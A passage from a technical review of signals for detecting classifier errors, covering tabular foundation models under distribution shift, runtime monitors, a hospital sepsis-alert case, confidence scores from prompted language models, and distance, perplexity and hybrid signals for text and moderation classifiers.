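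Worst-group coverage may also penalise accurate models. If a classifier is right 97% of the time, sets that always include its top prediction cover at least 97% of rows. To lower coverage to 90%, the procedure has to leave some sets empty, and an empty set never contains the correct class. De Melo Costa and colleagues' definition does not exclude empty sets, and including them would reduce the score for the whole dataset to zero. Nearest neighbours, the least accurate model in the comparison, has the best score, which fits this explanation. The results are a reason to check a foundation model's confidence on labelled rows, but they do not show that it ranks errors worse than a boosted model's confidence.

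### Foundation models under distribution shift

De Melo Costa and colleagues did not test their models under shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, did so with nine foundation models and three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of real tables with built-in shifts:

- Childhood Lead predicts high lead levels in children's blood, with a shift in household poverty. It produced the largest loss of AUC.
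- HELOC predicts whether people will repay a credit line secured on their home, with a shift in the proportions of the two classes. The loss was moderate.
- Voting predicts whether people vote, with the southern United States held out of the context. It produced the smallest loss.

The losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better on familiar rows generally also did better on shifted rows. Pretraining on real rather than synthetic tables did not reduce the loss. Loza and colleagues call label shift the most important type of shift, although the dataset with label shift did not have the largest loss.

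They measured accuracy and not monitoring signals, but the small loss on Voting is relevant to monitoring too. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever voters came from a new region would correctly detect a shift that had hardly reduced accuracy.

Memory and computation also limit which signals are practical. The foundation model LimiX could not process the 11,807 context rows of Childhood Lead on a 47-gigabyte graphics processor, so Loza and colleagues reduced the context and split up the test rows. A disagreement signal that needs several passes through the model would multiply the computation.

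### New entities and unknown classes

Rows in a table often belong to an entity, such as a patient, a seller or a machine. A monitor should accept a new seller's listing in a known product category but reject a listing from a category the classifier has never learned. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that foundation models make these two cases hard to tell apart. On one table, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 for known classes from new entities and 0.76 for an unknown class. Raising a confidence threshold would therefore reject the new entities before the unknown class.

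They explain this with a simplified model, in which the labelled rows of the context vote on the class and closer rows have more weight:

p(y | x) = (α π_y + weight of context rows with class y) / (α + weight of all context rows)

Here π_y is the prior probability of class *y* and α is the strength of the prior. With two equally likely classes and α = 1, nearby rows of a single class with a total weight of 9 give a confidence of 95%. If the new row is further away, so that the total weight drops to 0.1, confidence falls to 55%, whatever the true class. A ReLU network instead becomes more confident far from the data.

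Real foundation models only partly follow this pattern. On three tables, confidence rose with distance from the context, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) detected unknown classes with an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.23.

The usual random split hides the problem because it puts rows from the same entities in both the context and the test set. On six tables, replacing familiar entities with new ones in the known-class test rows lowered the AUROC of all eight detectors by 5 to 16 points. In a controlled comparison, MSP lost 8.5 to 9.2 points on three foundation models, 5.1 on the boosted model CatBoost and 2.1 on TabM, a neural network trained on each table.

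Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD) estimates how known classes from new entities should score:

1. Remove a group of entities from the context and classify their rows using the rest, so that they become new entities with known labels. Repeat for the other groups.
2. Record the resulting distribution of the confidence and of three distances. One distance uses all columns, one uses only the directions that separate the known classes, and one uses the model's internal features.
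3. Convert each signal for a new row into its position within these distributions.
4. Combine the distances, giving less weight to those that react strongly to new entities. Then add the confidence, weighted by the share of removed rows that the model still classified with more than 90% confidence.

The second distance ignores columns that differ between entities but not between classes, so it would miss an unknown class that differs only in those columns. CCD keeps the other distances for this reason.

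Across 14 tables in which all test rows came from new entities, CCD had an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.742 for nearest neighbours and 0.566 for MSP. The best detector from earlier work, an unsupervised use of TabPFN, averaged 0.749, and CCD's lead over it was not statistically significant. On its worst table, CCD scored 0.488, slightly below chance.

These results concern unknown classes, not errors on known ones. If a classifier makes more mistakes on new entities, its low confidence on them is a useful warning. CCD treats that drop in confidence as normal, so it could be a worse failure detector than MSP, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

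### Three monitors on tables and images

A monitor designed for one kind of data may not work on another. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tested three monitors for neural networks on both tables and images:

- DeepInfer works backwards through the network to find conditions on the input columns under which the output should be reliable. At runtime, it compares the number of violated conditions with thresholds from validation data.
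- SelfChecker estimates which class an input resembles at each layer, using kernel density. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers favour a different class from the final prediction.
- Prophecy trains a small decision tree at each layer to separate right predictions from wrong ones, then takes a majority vote.

Pinconschi and colleagues first had to change two of the three monitors. They stabilised the covariance matrix in SelfChecker's density estimate, which had crashed on tabular data, and applied DeepInfer's conditions to an inner layer so that it could process images. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the monitor's verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

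| Monitor | Reported average, 29 networks on four tables | Reported result, one network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The ranking of the first two reverses between tables and images. Prophecy did poorly on images because its training data contained few errors. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, its MCC rose to 0.50. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) later cut the monitor's average runtime by about 70%, mainly on image networks.

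The detailed counts cast serious doubt on the tabular results. The first network for predicting bank customers' decisions made 202 errors on 1,058 test rows, but the counts for the three monitors imply 648, 538 and 232 errors. DeepInfer's totals match the true number of errors on all 30 networks if the counts of right and wrong predictions among those it rejected were swapped. Correcting this apparent swap reduces DeepInfer's average MCC on tables from 0.41 to about −0.05, and its result on images from 0.62 to 0.22.

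SelfChecker's result on images is more trustworthy. In a separate run that reproduced the original study, it caught 64% of errors and rejected 3% of correct predictions, and these counts match the network's 1,955 errors. The study did not include MSP, the simplest signal, so it cannot show whether any of the three monitors does better.

### How tabular classifiers fail in use

The data in a table can change meaning while the column names stay the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists common causes of this in hospitals, and its supplement gives figures for several of them.

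**Changed coding or units.** When American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. A classifier that used these codes received different inputs even though the patients had not changed. Encoding can also change by accident. When Pinconschi and colleagues rebuilt a bank dataset, their one-hot encoding produced columns that the existing networks did not expect, which they had to remove. A wrong number of columns usually stops the program, but two columns in the wrong order may not stop it.

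**Broken data feeds.** A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and changing the model's inputs fixed the problem. If a feed stops completely and the pipeline fills the gaps with averages, rows look more typical and distance signals may fall. Range checks and counts of missing values detect many of these faults more directly than confidence does.

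**New populations.** A model for rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its training data and 0.74 at a public hospital. Distance signals may detect such a change in population if the new patients' records differ from the training data, but Ulmer and colleagues' results show that they can miss it.

A classifier can fail when the link between its input columns and the outcome changes, which is called concept shift. The spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, made older predictions of heart disease inaccurate because patients with the same measurements now had a different risk. Changes in hospital routines can have a similar effect. In one analysis, the time of the order mattered more to a clinical prediction than the result did for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital starts ordering a test for everyone, the order no longer indicates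 that a doctor was worried. A monitor without labels can detect failures from concept shift only if the inputs change as well.

Performance can also decline gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model would miss about one more case and raise about seven more false alarms than among patients from its training period.

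### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to score patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the problem to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the same symptoms no longer implied the same risk.

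*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
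| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The total number of alerts hardly changed at first, because the hospitals had fewer and fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert was a clearer signal, and it had risen by more than half by the third week. A monitor could have tracked this share without labels.

It could not have determined the cause. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more alerts might have been justified. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures do not show how many of the extra alerts were false. An independent validation cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* found that the model identified only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

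COMPOSER, a later sepsis model with a built-in monitor, labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of predicting a risk. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) developed it with data from 515,720 patients and describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. They intended this to reduce false alarms from faulty data, missing values and distribution shift. Such a check works one patient at a time and can respond before a hospital-wide trend is visible, but only if the unfamiliar patients' records differ from those in the training data.

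## How signals behave and fail on text classifiers

Developers build text classifiers in three main ways, and the choice determines what a monitor can read.

A fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT, ELECTRA or RoBERTa, is a transformer that turns a whole text into one feature vector. A final layer, trained on labelled texts, converts the vector into logits, so every signal that works on an image network is also available here. The smaller versions of these encoders have about 110 million parameters and take little compute to run.

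To build a language model with a classification head, a developer takes a model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds a layer that scores classes, and fine-tunes the model on labelled texts. *CLSGen* (2026) uses two heads, one that outputs class probabilities and one that writes an explanation. Like an encoder, a language model with a classification head has logits and features, but running it many times to measure disagreement takes far more compute.

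A prompted language model can classify text without labelled training texts. It receives an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and writes the label as text. It has no layer with one logit per class, so the monitor must compute a confidence score another way.

Distance signals are also harder to apply to general-purpose language models, because their pretraining data are enormous and usually unpublished. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) instead measures distance from the features of answers known to be good. The method computes this distance for every token in an answer and averages the results, because earlier versions with one vector per answer did worse than trivial baselines. The tests covered question answering and summarisation, so they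 do not show how well distance works with a classification head.

### Confidence from a prompted model

The first option is the probability of the label token. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 as the next token and "negative" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 going to tokens such as "The" or a capitalised "Positive". The confidence is 0.60 if the monitor uses the raw value and 0.80 if it divides by the total for the two labels. The share that goes to other tokens varies from text to text, so the two measures can rank texts differently.

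Label names affect this score. The labels "very positive" and "very negative" share a first token, so the probability of that token alone cannot distinguish them. The monitor has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each label, which tends to penalise long names. A model may also favour one name regardless of the text. If it gives "positive" three times the probability of "negative" on a blank review, and this bias carries over, a review that favours neither class is labelled "positive" with 75% confidence.

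According to *CLSGen*, token probabilities are known to be sensitive to tokenisation and do not reflect the full reasoning process. A model that has just written "so the review is negative" will almost certainly write "negative" as its label, whether or not its reasoning is sound, so a high probability shows only that the label matches the reasoning.

Repeated sampling needs only the model's written answers. The monitor sends the same prompt several times with some randomness and uses the share of answers that agree as its score. With four samples and two classes, the score can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the model gives a text a particular label 90% of the time, all four samples agree on that label in 66% of cases. At 99%, they agree in 96% of cases, so most texts at either level get a score of 1. Prompt wording biases this score too, because every sample uses the same prompt and is affected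 by any preference the wording creates.

The third option is to ask the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the wording of the request matters. A prompt can ask for a label and a number together, or for the two most likely labels with a number for each. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) instead supplies a label, asks how likely it is to be correct, and averages the replies over several runs. Its prompt has to specify that the number refers to the supplied label, not the one the model would have chosen.

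A model's stated confidence contains information beyond its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations just after its answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what six summaries of token probability could explain. This finding doesn't show that the additional information helps to identify errors.

Published comparisons can omit details that would change the result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that one 2024 comparison favoured token probabilities over stated confidence for less common questions without specifying the prompt or position it used to read the probabilities.

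### Which score finds errors best

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares these scores on two-class (SST-2) and five-class (SST-5) film reviews, Amazon product matches and Yahoo question topics. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. AUARC is the accuracy of the accepted predictions averaged over all rejection rates, roughly 1 − AURC, so higher is better. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

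| Confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| Label-token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Agreement of four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated numbers for two labels | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.734 | 2.3 |
| Stated number, averaged over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
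| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |

None of the scores is strong. Random numbers, which contain no information about errors, had a lower calibration error than every method except asking for two labels.

The model uses very few distinct values for its stated confidence, so an operator has few rejection thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but an operator who wanted 98% had to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

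Such ties can also distort an evaluation. Suppose 60% of texts share the highest score and the model classifies 80% of them correctly. No threshold can separate these texts, so accuracy should stay at 80% however many of them the monitor rejects. Some evaluation code instead draws a straight line from 80% up to 100% at full rejection, which adds 0.06 to the AUARC. With this method, agreement between four samples had the highest AUARC of five scores, at 0.808, but with the correct calculation it had the lowest, at 0.683.

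Merdjanovska and colleagues break the ties by using the probabilities of the digits that the model could have written:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

For example, a model might write 95 after assigning probabilities of 0.8 to 9 and 0.2 to 8 for the tens digit, and 0.9 to 5 and 0.1 to 0 for the units digit. The confidence is then the probability-weighted average, 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. This method produced between 630 and 2,227 different values per dataset. On SST-2, an operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of reviews.

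The method has the best AUARC in the table, but its lead over asking for two labels is only 0.002, and its AUROC is lower. It also requires token probabilities, which several commercial interfaces do not return. Without them, asking for two labels is the better choice on these results. The results come from a model that is more than a year old, so a developer should repeat the comparison on the model in use.

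### Distance and confidence in fine-tuned encoders

Most work on failure detection for text concerns encoders. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) published an early comparison, *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*. They fine-tuned ELECTRA on three tasks: deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better), computed as a sum rather than an average, so values are comparable only within a column.

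| Signal | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 |
| MSP, trained with a penalty on confident errors | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, with spectral normalisation | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, averaged MSP | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged MSP | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |

Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on all three tasks and roughly matched an ensemble with a fraction of the computation. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances, improved Mahalanobis distance slightly further. Part of the gap on MRPC exists because MSP was a weak baseline there. Its result varied widely between training runs, and the penalty on confident errors removed most of its disadvantage, though the same penalty made MSP worse on CoLA.

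These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that distance misses ambiguous inputs. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on two classes produces two tight, well-separated clusters, so an ambiguous text between them is far from both class means and distance detects it. Distance did worse than MSP when Vazhentsev and colleagues classified individual words as names of people, places or organisations, with an area of 10.3 against 6.1 for MSP.

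They also simulated a system in which people label the rejected texts. When people labelled 20% of the MRPC pairs, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.7% with MSP, 95.2% with normalised Mahalanobis distance and 96.0% with Monte Carlo dropout. Most of the gain therefore came from rejecting texts at all, and the choice of signal added about a point.

### A hybrid of distance and confidence

The advantage of distance did not hold on more ambiguous tasks. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, tested eight datasets, five of them for toxic language, and proposed a combined signal called HUQ. It replaces raw values with ranks, because distances and probabilities are on different scales. The monitor ranks each new text against a reference set and treats it in one of three ways:

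1. If the text is close to the training data and the classifier is confident, the signal is the rank of 1 − MSP among the nearby reference texts only.
2. If the text is close but the classifier is very unsure, the signal is the rank of 1 − MSP among all reference texts.
3. If the text is not close, the signal is (1 − α) × the rank of its distance + α × the rank of 1 − MSP, both among all reference texts.

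With 1,000 reference texts, 150 of them nearby, a text of the first kind scores at most 150, while an ambiguous one might score 980. If α is 0.5, a distant text that ranks 900th by distance and 300th by 1 − MSP scores 600. The developer chooses α and the two thresholds by testing combinations on labelled texts.

The next table gives results for ELECTRA, again as summed areas where lower is better.

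| Dataset | Task | MSP | Mahalanobis | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Toxicity | 27 | 12 | 11 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity, mostly implicit | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Jigsaw | Toxicity | 112 | 101 | 95 |
| Twitter | Hate and offensive language | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| ImplicitHate | Toxicity, mostly implicit | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five classes | 446 | 459 | 434 |
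| Amazon | Product reviews | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

Distance outperformed confidence on three of the eight datasets with ELECTRA and on five with BERT. Only on ParaDetox and ToxiGen did it do so with both models, and on ToxiGen the difference was within the variation between training runs. HUQ had the best result on six datasets with ELECTRA. Its clearest gain was on 20 Newsgroups, where its area was 12% smaller than that of the better of its two components. It adds less than 5% to the running time, while an ensemble adds about 400%.

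HUQ helped least where the test texts differed most from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. A version of HUQ with a different distance signal gained at most 1.8% on Amazon, Jigsaw and ImplicitHate, where the second classifier was most successful, and 11% on ToxiGen, where it failed completely. They attribute this to errors on shifted data coming mainly from unfamiliar texts, which distance already detects well. The Amazon result contradicts this explanation, because the shift there was the easiest to detect, yet distance did far worse than confidence.

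### Medical notes and difficult sentences

In 2025, Vazhentsev and colleagues studied medical text classifiers that can withhold a prediction when uncertainty is high. The tasks were using hospital notes to predict deaths, assigning medical codes to hospital records and classifying outpatient visits.

In *To Predict or Not to Predict*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tested nine signals on classifying texts as easy or difficult to read, a task that depends on style rather than topic. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. On new texts from the same collection, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than MSP in Arabic (0.67 versus 0.64), English (0.72 versus 0.70) and Russian (0.75 versus 0.65), though the difference in English was not statistically significant.

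The higher AUROC brought little practical benefit. Rejecting the least certain 10% of English texts raised the F1 score by 3.2 points with MSP and 3.0 with Mahalanobis distance. The abstract recommends Monte Carlo dropout as consistently strong. On familiar data, however, the averaged MSP from dropout had a slightly lower AUROC than ordinary MSP in Arabic, English and Russian, and took 13 times as long to compute.

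The evidence for dropout comes from shifted data. When Khallaf and Sharoff applied the classifier to encyclopedia articles and Spanish news, rejecting texts helped less than on unshifted data, whichever signal was used. Distance signals varied most and sometimes lowered the F1 score, while dropout remained comparatively effective. Their reported areas under the risk–coverage curve, from 0.72 to 0.95, are less trustworthy because they would mean that most accepted predictions were wrong, although the classifier's average F1 score was 0.83.

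### A change of topic and a change of meaning

A text can be unfamiliar in two ways, which affect confidence and density differently. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features *s*, which depend on the label, and background features *b*, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "film" is background. To a classifier trained on film reviews, a book review that calls a novel beautifully written has unfamiliar background features. A request that belongs to none of a classifier's known classes has unfamiliar semantic features.

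If the two sets of features are independent, the probability of a label is

p(y | x) = p(b) p(s | y) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(b) p(s | y′) p(y′)

The term p(b) cancels out of the fraction, so the background doesn't affect an ideal classifier's confidence, but it does affect the density of the text, which is p(b) p(s). Suppose "film" is 100 times as common as "book" in the training reviews, and "beautifully" is nine times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. If the classes are equally common, "film" with "beautifully" and "book" with "beautifully" both give 90% confidence that the review is positive, but the second pair has one hundredth of the density of the first.

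For text, the usual density signal is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

*T* is the number of tokens, and a high score means the text is hard to predict. Arora and colleagues computed this score with a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on the training texts and compared it with the MSP of a RoBERTa classifier. The table gives the AUROC for recognising the new texts as unfamiliar. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second.

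| Training texts | New texts | Main change | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 | New classes |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Ten other categories | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 | New classes |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 points |
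| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 points |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 points |

Confidence detected new meanings better than perplexity did, while perplexity detected new backgrounds better in all but one of 12 pairs. But a new background often doesn't reduce accuracy. The classifier for short film reviews was slightly more accurate on business reviews than on film reviews, even though perplexity flagged nearly all the business reviews.

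MSP's low scores are partly a strength for failure detection. Across the 12 background changes, the rank correlation between accuracy loss and AUROC is 0.83 for MSP and 0.20 for perplexity. MSP thus reacted mainly to changes that caused errors, while perplexity reacted to changes whether or not they caused errors.

### New words, topics and languages

Encoders and language models split an unknown word into familiar pieces, so a new product name or slang term never produces an error message. If the label doesn't depend on the new term, the prediction may still be right. If it does, as with a new insult, the classifier has to rely on the surrounding words. Errors with the highest uncertainty are easier to catch. Khallaf and Sharoff found that these often involved unusual vocabulary, many clauses or dense punctuation, or came from fields and genres missing from the training data.

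A change of genre can lower performance more than a new language does. In the same study, the average F1 score for English, which was in the training data, fell from 0.86 on the original collection to 0.72 on encyclopedia articles. Spanish, which was not in the training data, scored 0.69 on the same kind of articles. Most of the drop therefore came from the change of genre, which a monitor that checked only the language would have missed.

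Dialect can be harder to handle than a foreign language, because its words may appear in the training data with wrong labels. If annotators often marked harmless remarks in one dialect as toxic, the classifier learns to do the same with high confidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that texts whose labels spread stereotypes can have low uncertainty. Confidence and distance won't reveal this problem, so detecting it requires labels from people who know the dialect.

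### Negation and irony

Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a text. Arora and colleagues tested whether signals can detect such small edits, using film reviews that people had changed as little as possible to reverse the correct label. The AUROC for separating edited reviews from originals was 0.535 for perplexity and 0.637 for MSP. Even a detector trained on both kinds of review reached only 0.775.

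Perplexity did even worse on sentence pairs in which the second sentence repeats the first with one word replaced by its antonym, with an AUROC of 0.045. The repetition made these pairs so predictable that they scored as more normal than ordinary pairs.

Errors caused by irony are hard to detect because the text contains no edit to find. "Wonderful, my train is cancelled again" contains a strongly positive word in a common type of sentence, so a classifier that relies on that word may be confident and wrong even though the text is close to the training data. A signal computed from the text alone therefore gives little evidence of the error. Previous messages or the author's history may show that the text is ironic, but the classifier usually does not receive them.

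### Labels on which people disagree

Toxicity, sentiment and similar categories depend partly on the reader. Suppose 60% of readers find a certain kind of comment offensive. If one annotator labels each comment, 60% of these comments will get the label "offensive", so a classifier that predicts "offensive" should have 60% confidence. If five annotators vote on each comment, the majority will choose "offensive" 68% of the time, so the classifier should have 68% confidence. The same classifier can therefore be well calibrated for one labelling procedure and badly calibrated for another.

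Density does not help with such comments, which may be among the most common in the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues built their Twitter test set from texts on which annotators disagreed strongly. On this set, both Mahalanobis distance and a more robust density signal did worse than MSP, with ELECTRA and with BERT. HUQ improved on MSP by only 1% with ELECTRA, less than the variation between training runs.

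Errors on disputed texts also differ from other errors, because some annotators may have agreed with the classifier. If two of five did, counting its answer as an error treats a minority opinion as a mistake. An evaluator who keeps the individual votes, rather than a single label per text, can check whether the monitor's signal rises with disagreement.

### Short, long and repetitive texts

The total probability of a text falls with every token, so a long text looks unusual regardless of its content. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens, but the average is unreliable for short texts. Suppose the negative log probability of a token has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 3, and tokens are independent. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the perplexity of an ordinary text ranges from about 9 to 180 for four tokens, but only from about 35 to 47 for 400 tokens. A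 threshold that suits long articles will therefore reject many harmless short comments, so developers need separate thresholds for different lengths.

Repetition lowers perplexity. Adding 20 tokens that the language model predicts with 90% probability each lowers the perplexity of a 20-token text from 40 to about 7. The next table shows the effect on MNLI, again as the AUROC for recognising altered sentence pairs as unfamiliar.

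| Alteration | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| "and false is not true" added | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| A spelling error in one word | 0.439 | 0.577 |

Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a monitor based on perplexity.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and many pipelines cut off the rest of a longer text. If a threat comes in the last paragraph of a long post, neither the classifier nor a monitor that uses its outputs receives it. Checking the number of tokens detects truncation more reliably than any uncertainty signal.

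### Shortcut words

A classifier may learn to rely on words that appear with a label in the training data but do not determine it. In MNLI, two sentences that share many words often have the label "implies". The HANS test set contains pairs that share words but differ in meaning, such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". MSP detected these pairs with an AUROC of only 0.55, because the shortcut made the classifier confident. Perplexity reached 0.98, but it probably detected the rigid templates used to produce the sentences. Natural examples of the same shortcut would lack these templates, so perplexity could not detect them this way.

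Sentence length can act as a shortcut too. In Khallaf and Sharoff's English training data, the middle half of the easy texts had 9 to 20 words, and the middle half of the difficult ones had 13 to 32. A classifier that mainly counted words would do fairly well on such data but would wrongly label a short sentence full of technical terms as easy, with high confidence. Developers can test for shortcuts by changing the suspected word or length without changing the correct label, then checking whether the prediction changes.

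### Moderation classifiers

Most of these problems occur in content moderation. A platform's classifier labels comments as acceptable or toxic, and the monitor sends doubtful cases to human moderators. New slang, irony and disputed labels are common, and some users try to avoid detection. Shortcut words can also cause harm. For example, Arora and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that was far less accurate on comments that mentioned certain demographic groups.

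The choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice of signal. On Jigsaw, HUQ reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by 15% compared with MSP when used with ELECTRA, but by only 3% with BERT. On ParaDetox, it reduced the area by more than half with both encoders. A platform therefore can't assume that a published gain will carry over to another model, even one trained on the same comments.

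Those results measure only ranking, but a platform that automatically removes comments above a stated probability also needs good calibration. Recent calibration figures for text come from tasks other than moderation. Khallaf and Sharoff measured an average error of about 0.15 for the MSP of their encoder on familiar texts, and the prompted scores that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested had errors of 0.20 to 0.30. Errors of this size would be too large for automatic removal, but a particular moderation classifier may be better or worse calibrated.

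A well-calibrated moderation classifier can become badly calibrated after deployment. Developers often train on data with many toxic examples because these are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose half the training comments are toxic but only 2% of the platform's comments are, and the comments within each class look the same in both. A prediction of "toxic" with 90% confidence corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. On the platform, the odds are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or 0.18 to 1, so only about 16% of such comments are actually toxic. If the platform knows the new share of toxic comments, it can correct the probabilities with the same formula. Otherwise it has to label a random sample of recent comments, including some that the classifier accepted with high confidence, because moderators who see only the doubtful cases will miss the confident errors.

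## Combining signals in one monitor

A second signal can improve a confidence-based monitor only if it separates errors from correct predictions among inputs with equal confidence. That is, P(error | c, s) must change with the second signal *s* when the confidence *c* is fixed. A signal can detect errors well on its own without meeting this condition.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,500 predictions and gets 220 wrong. A developer considers combining its confidence with signal A or signal B. For simplicity, each of the three is either low or high.

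| Predictions | Errors, by value of A | Errors, by value of B |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, signal low | 18 of 900 (2%) | 5 of 900 (0.6%) |
| High confidence, signal high | 2 of 100 (2%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Low confidence, signal low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 180 of 450 (40%) |
| Low confidence, signal high | 160 of 400 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| All, signal low | 58 of 1,000 (6%) | 185 of 1,350 (14%) |
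| All, signal high | 162 of 500 (32%) | 35 of 150 (23%) |

Used alone, signal A is much better than signal B, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.53. But A is high mainly when confidence is low, so it adds little information beyond the confidence. If the monitor rejects every low-confidence prediction and then the 100 others with a high A, the error rate among the remaining 900 is still 2%. Choosing those 100 by B instead lowers it to 0.6%.

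A developer can test whether a second signal adds information beyond confidence by sorting labelled predictions into narrow bands of confidence and computing the signal's AUROC within each band. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 in every band, the signal adds little.

### What confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim looked for signals like B in the features of image networks. Near any given input, a small change in ViT-B/16's 768 features has almost no effect on maximum softmax probability (MSP) unless it has a component along the gradient of MSP. A useful second signal must therefore respond to changes in some of the 767 directions perpendicular to that gradient. Even entropy usually meets this requirement when there are three or more classes, so only experiments can show which signals add information about errors.

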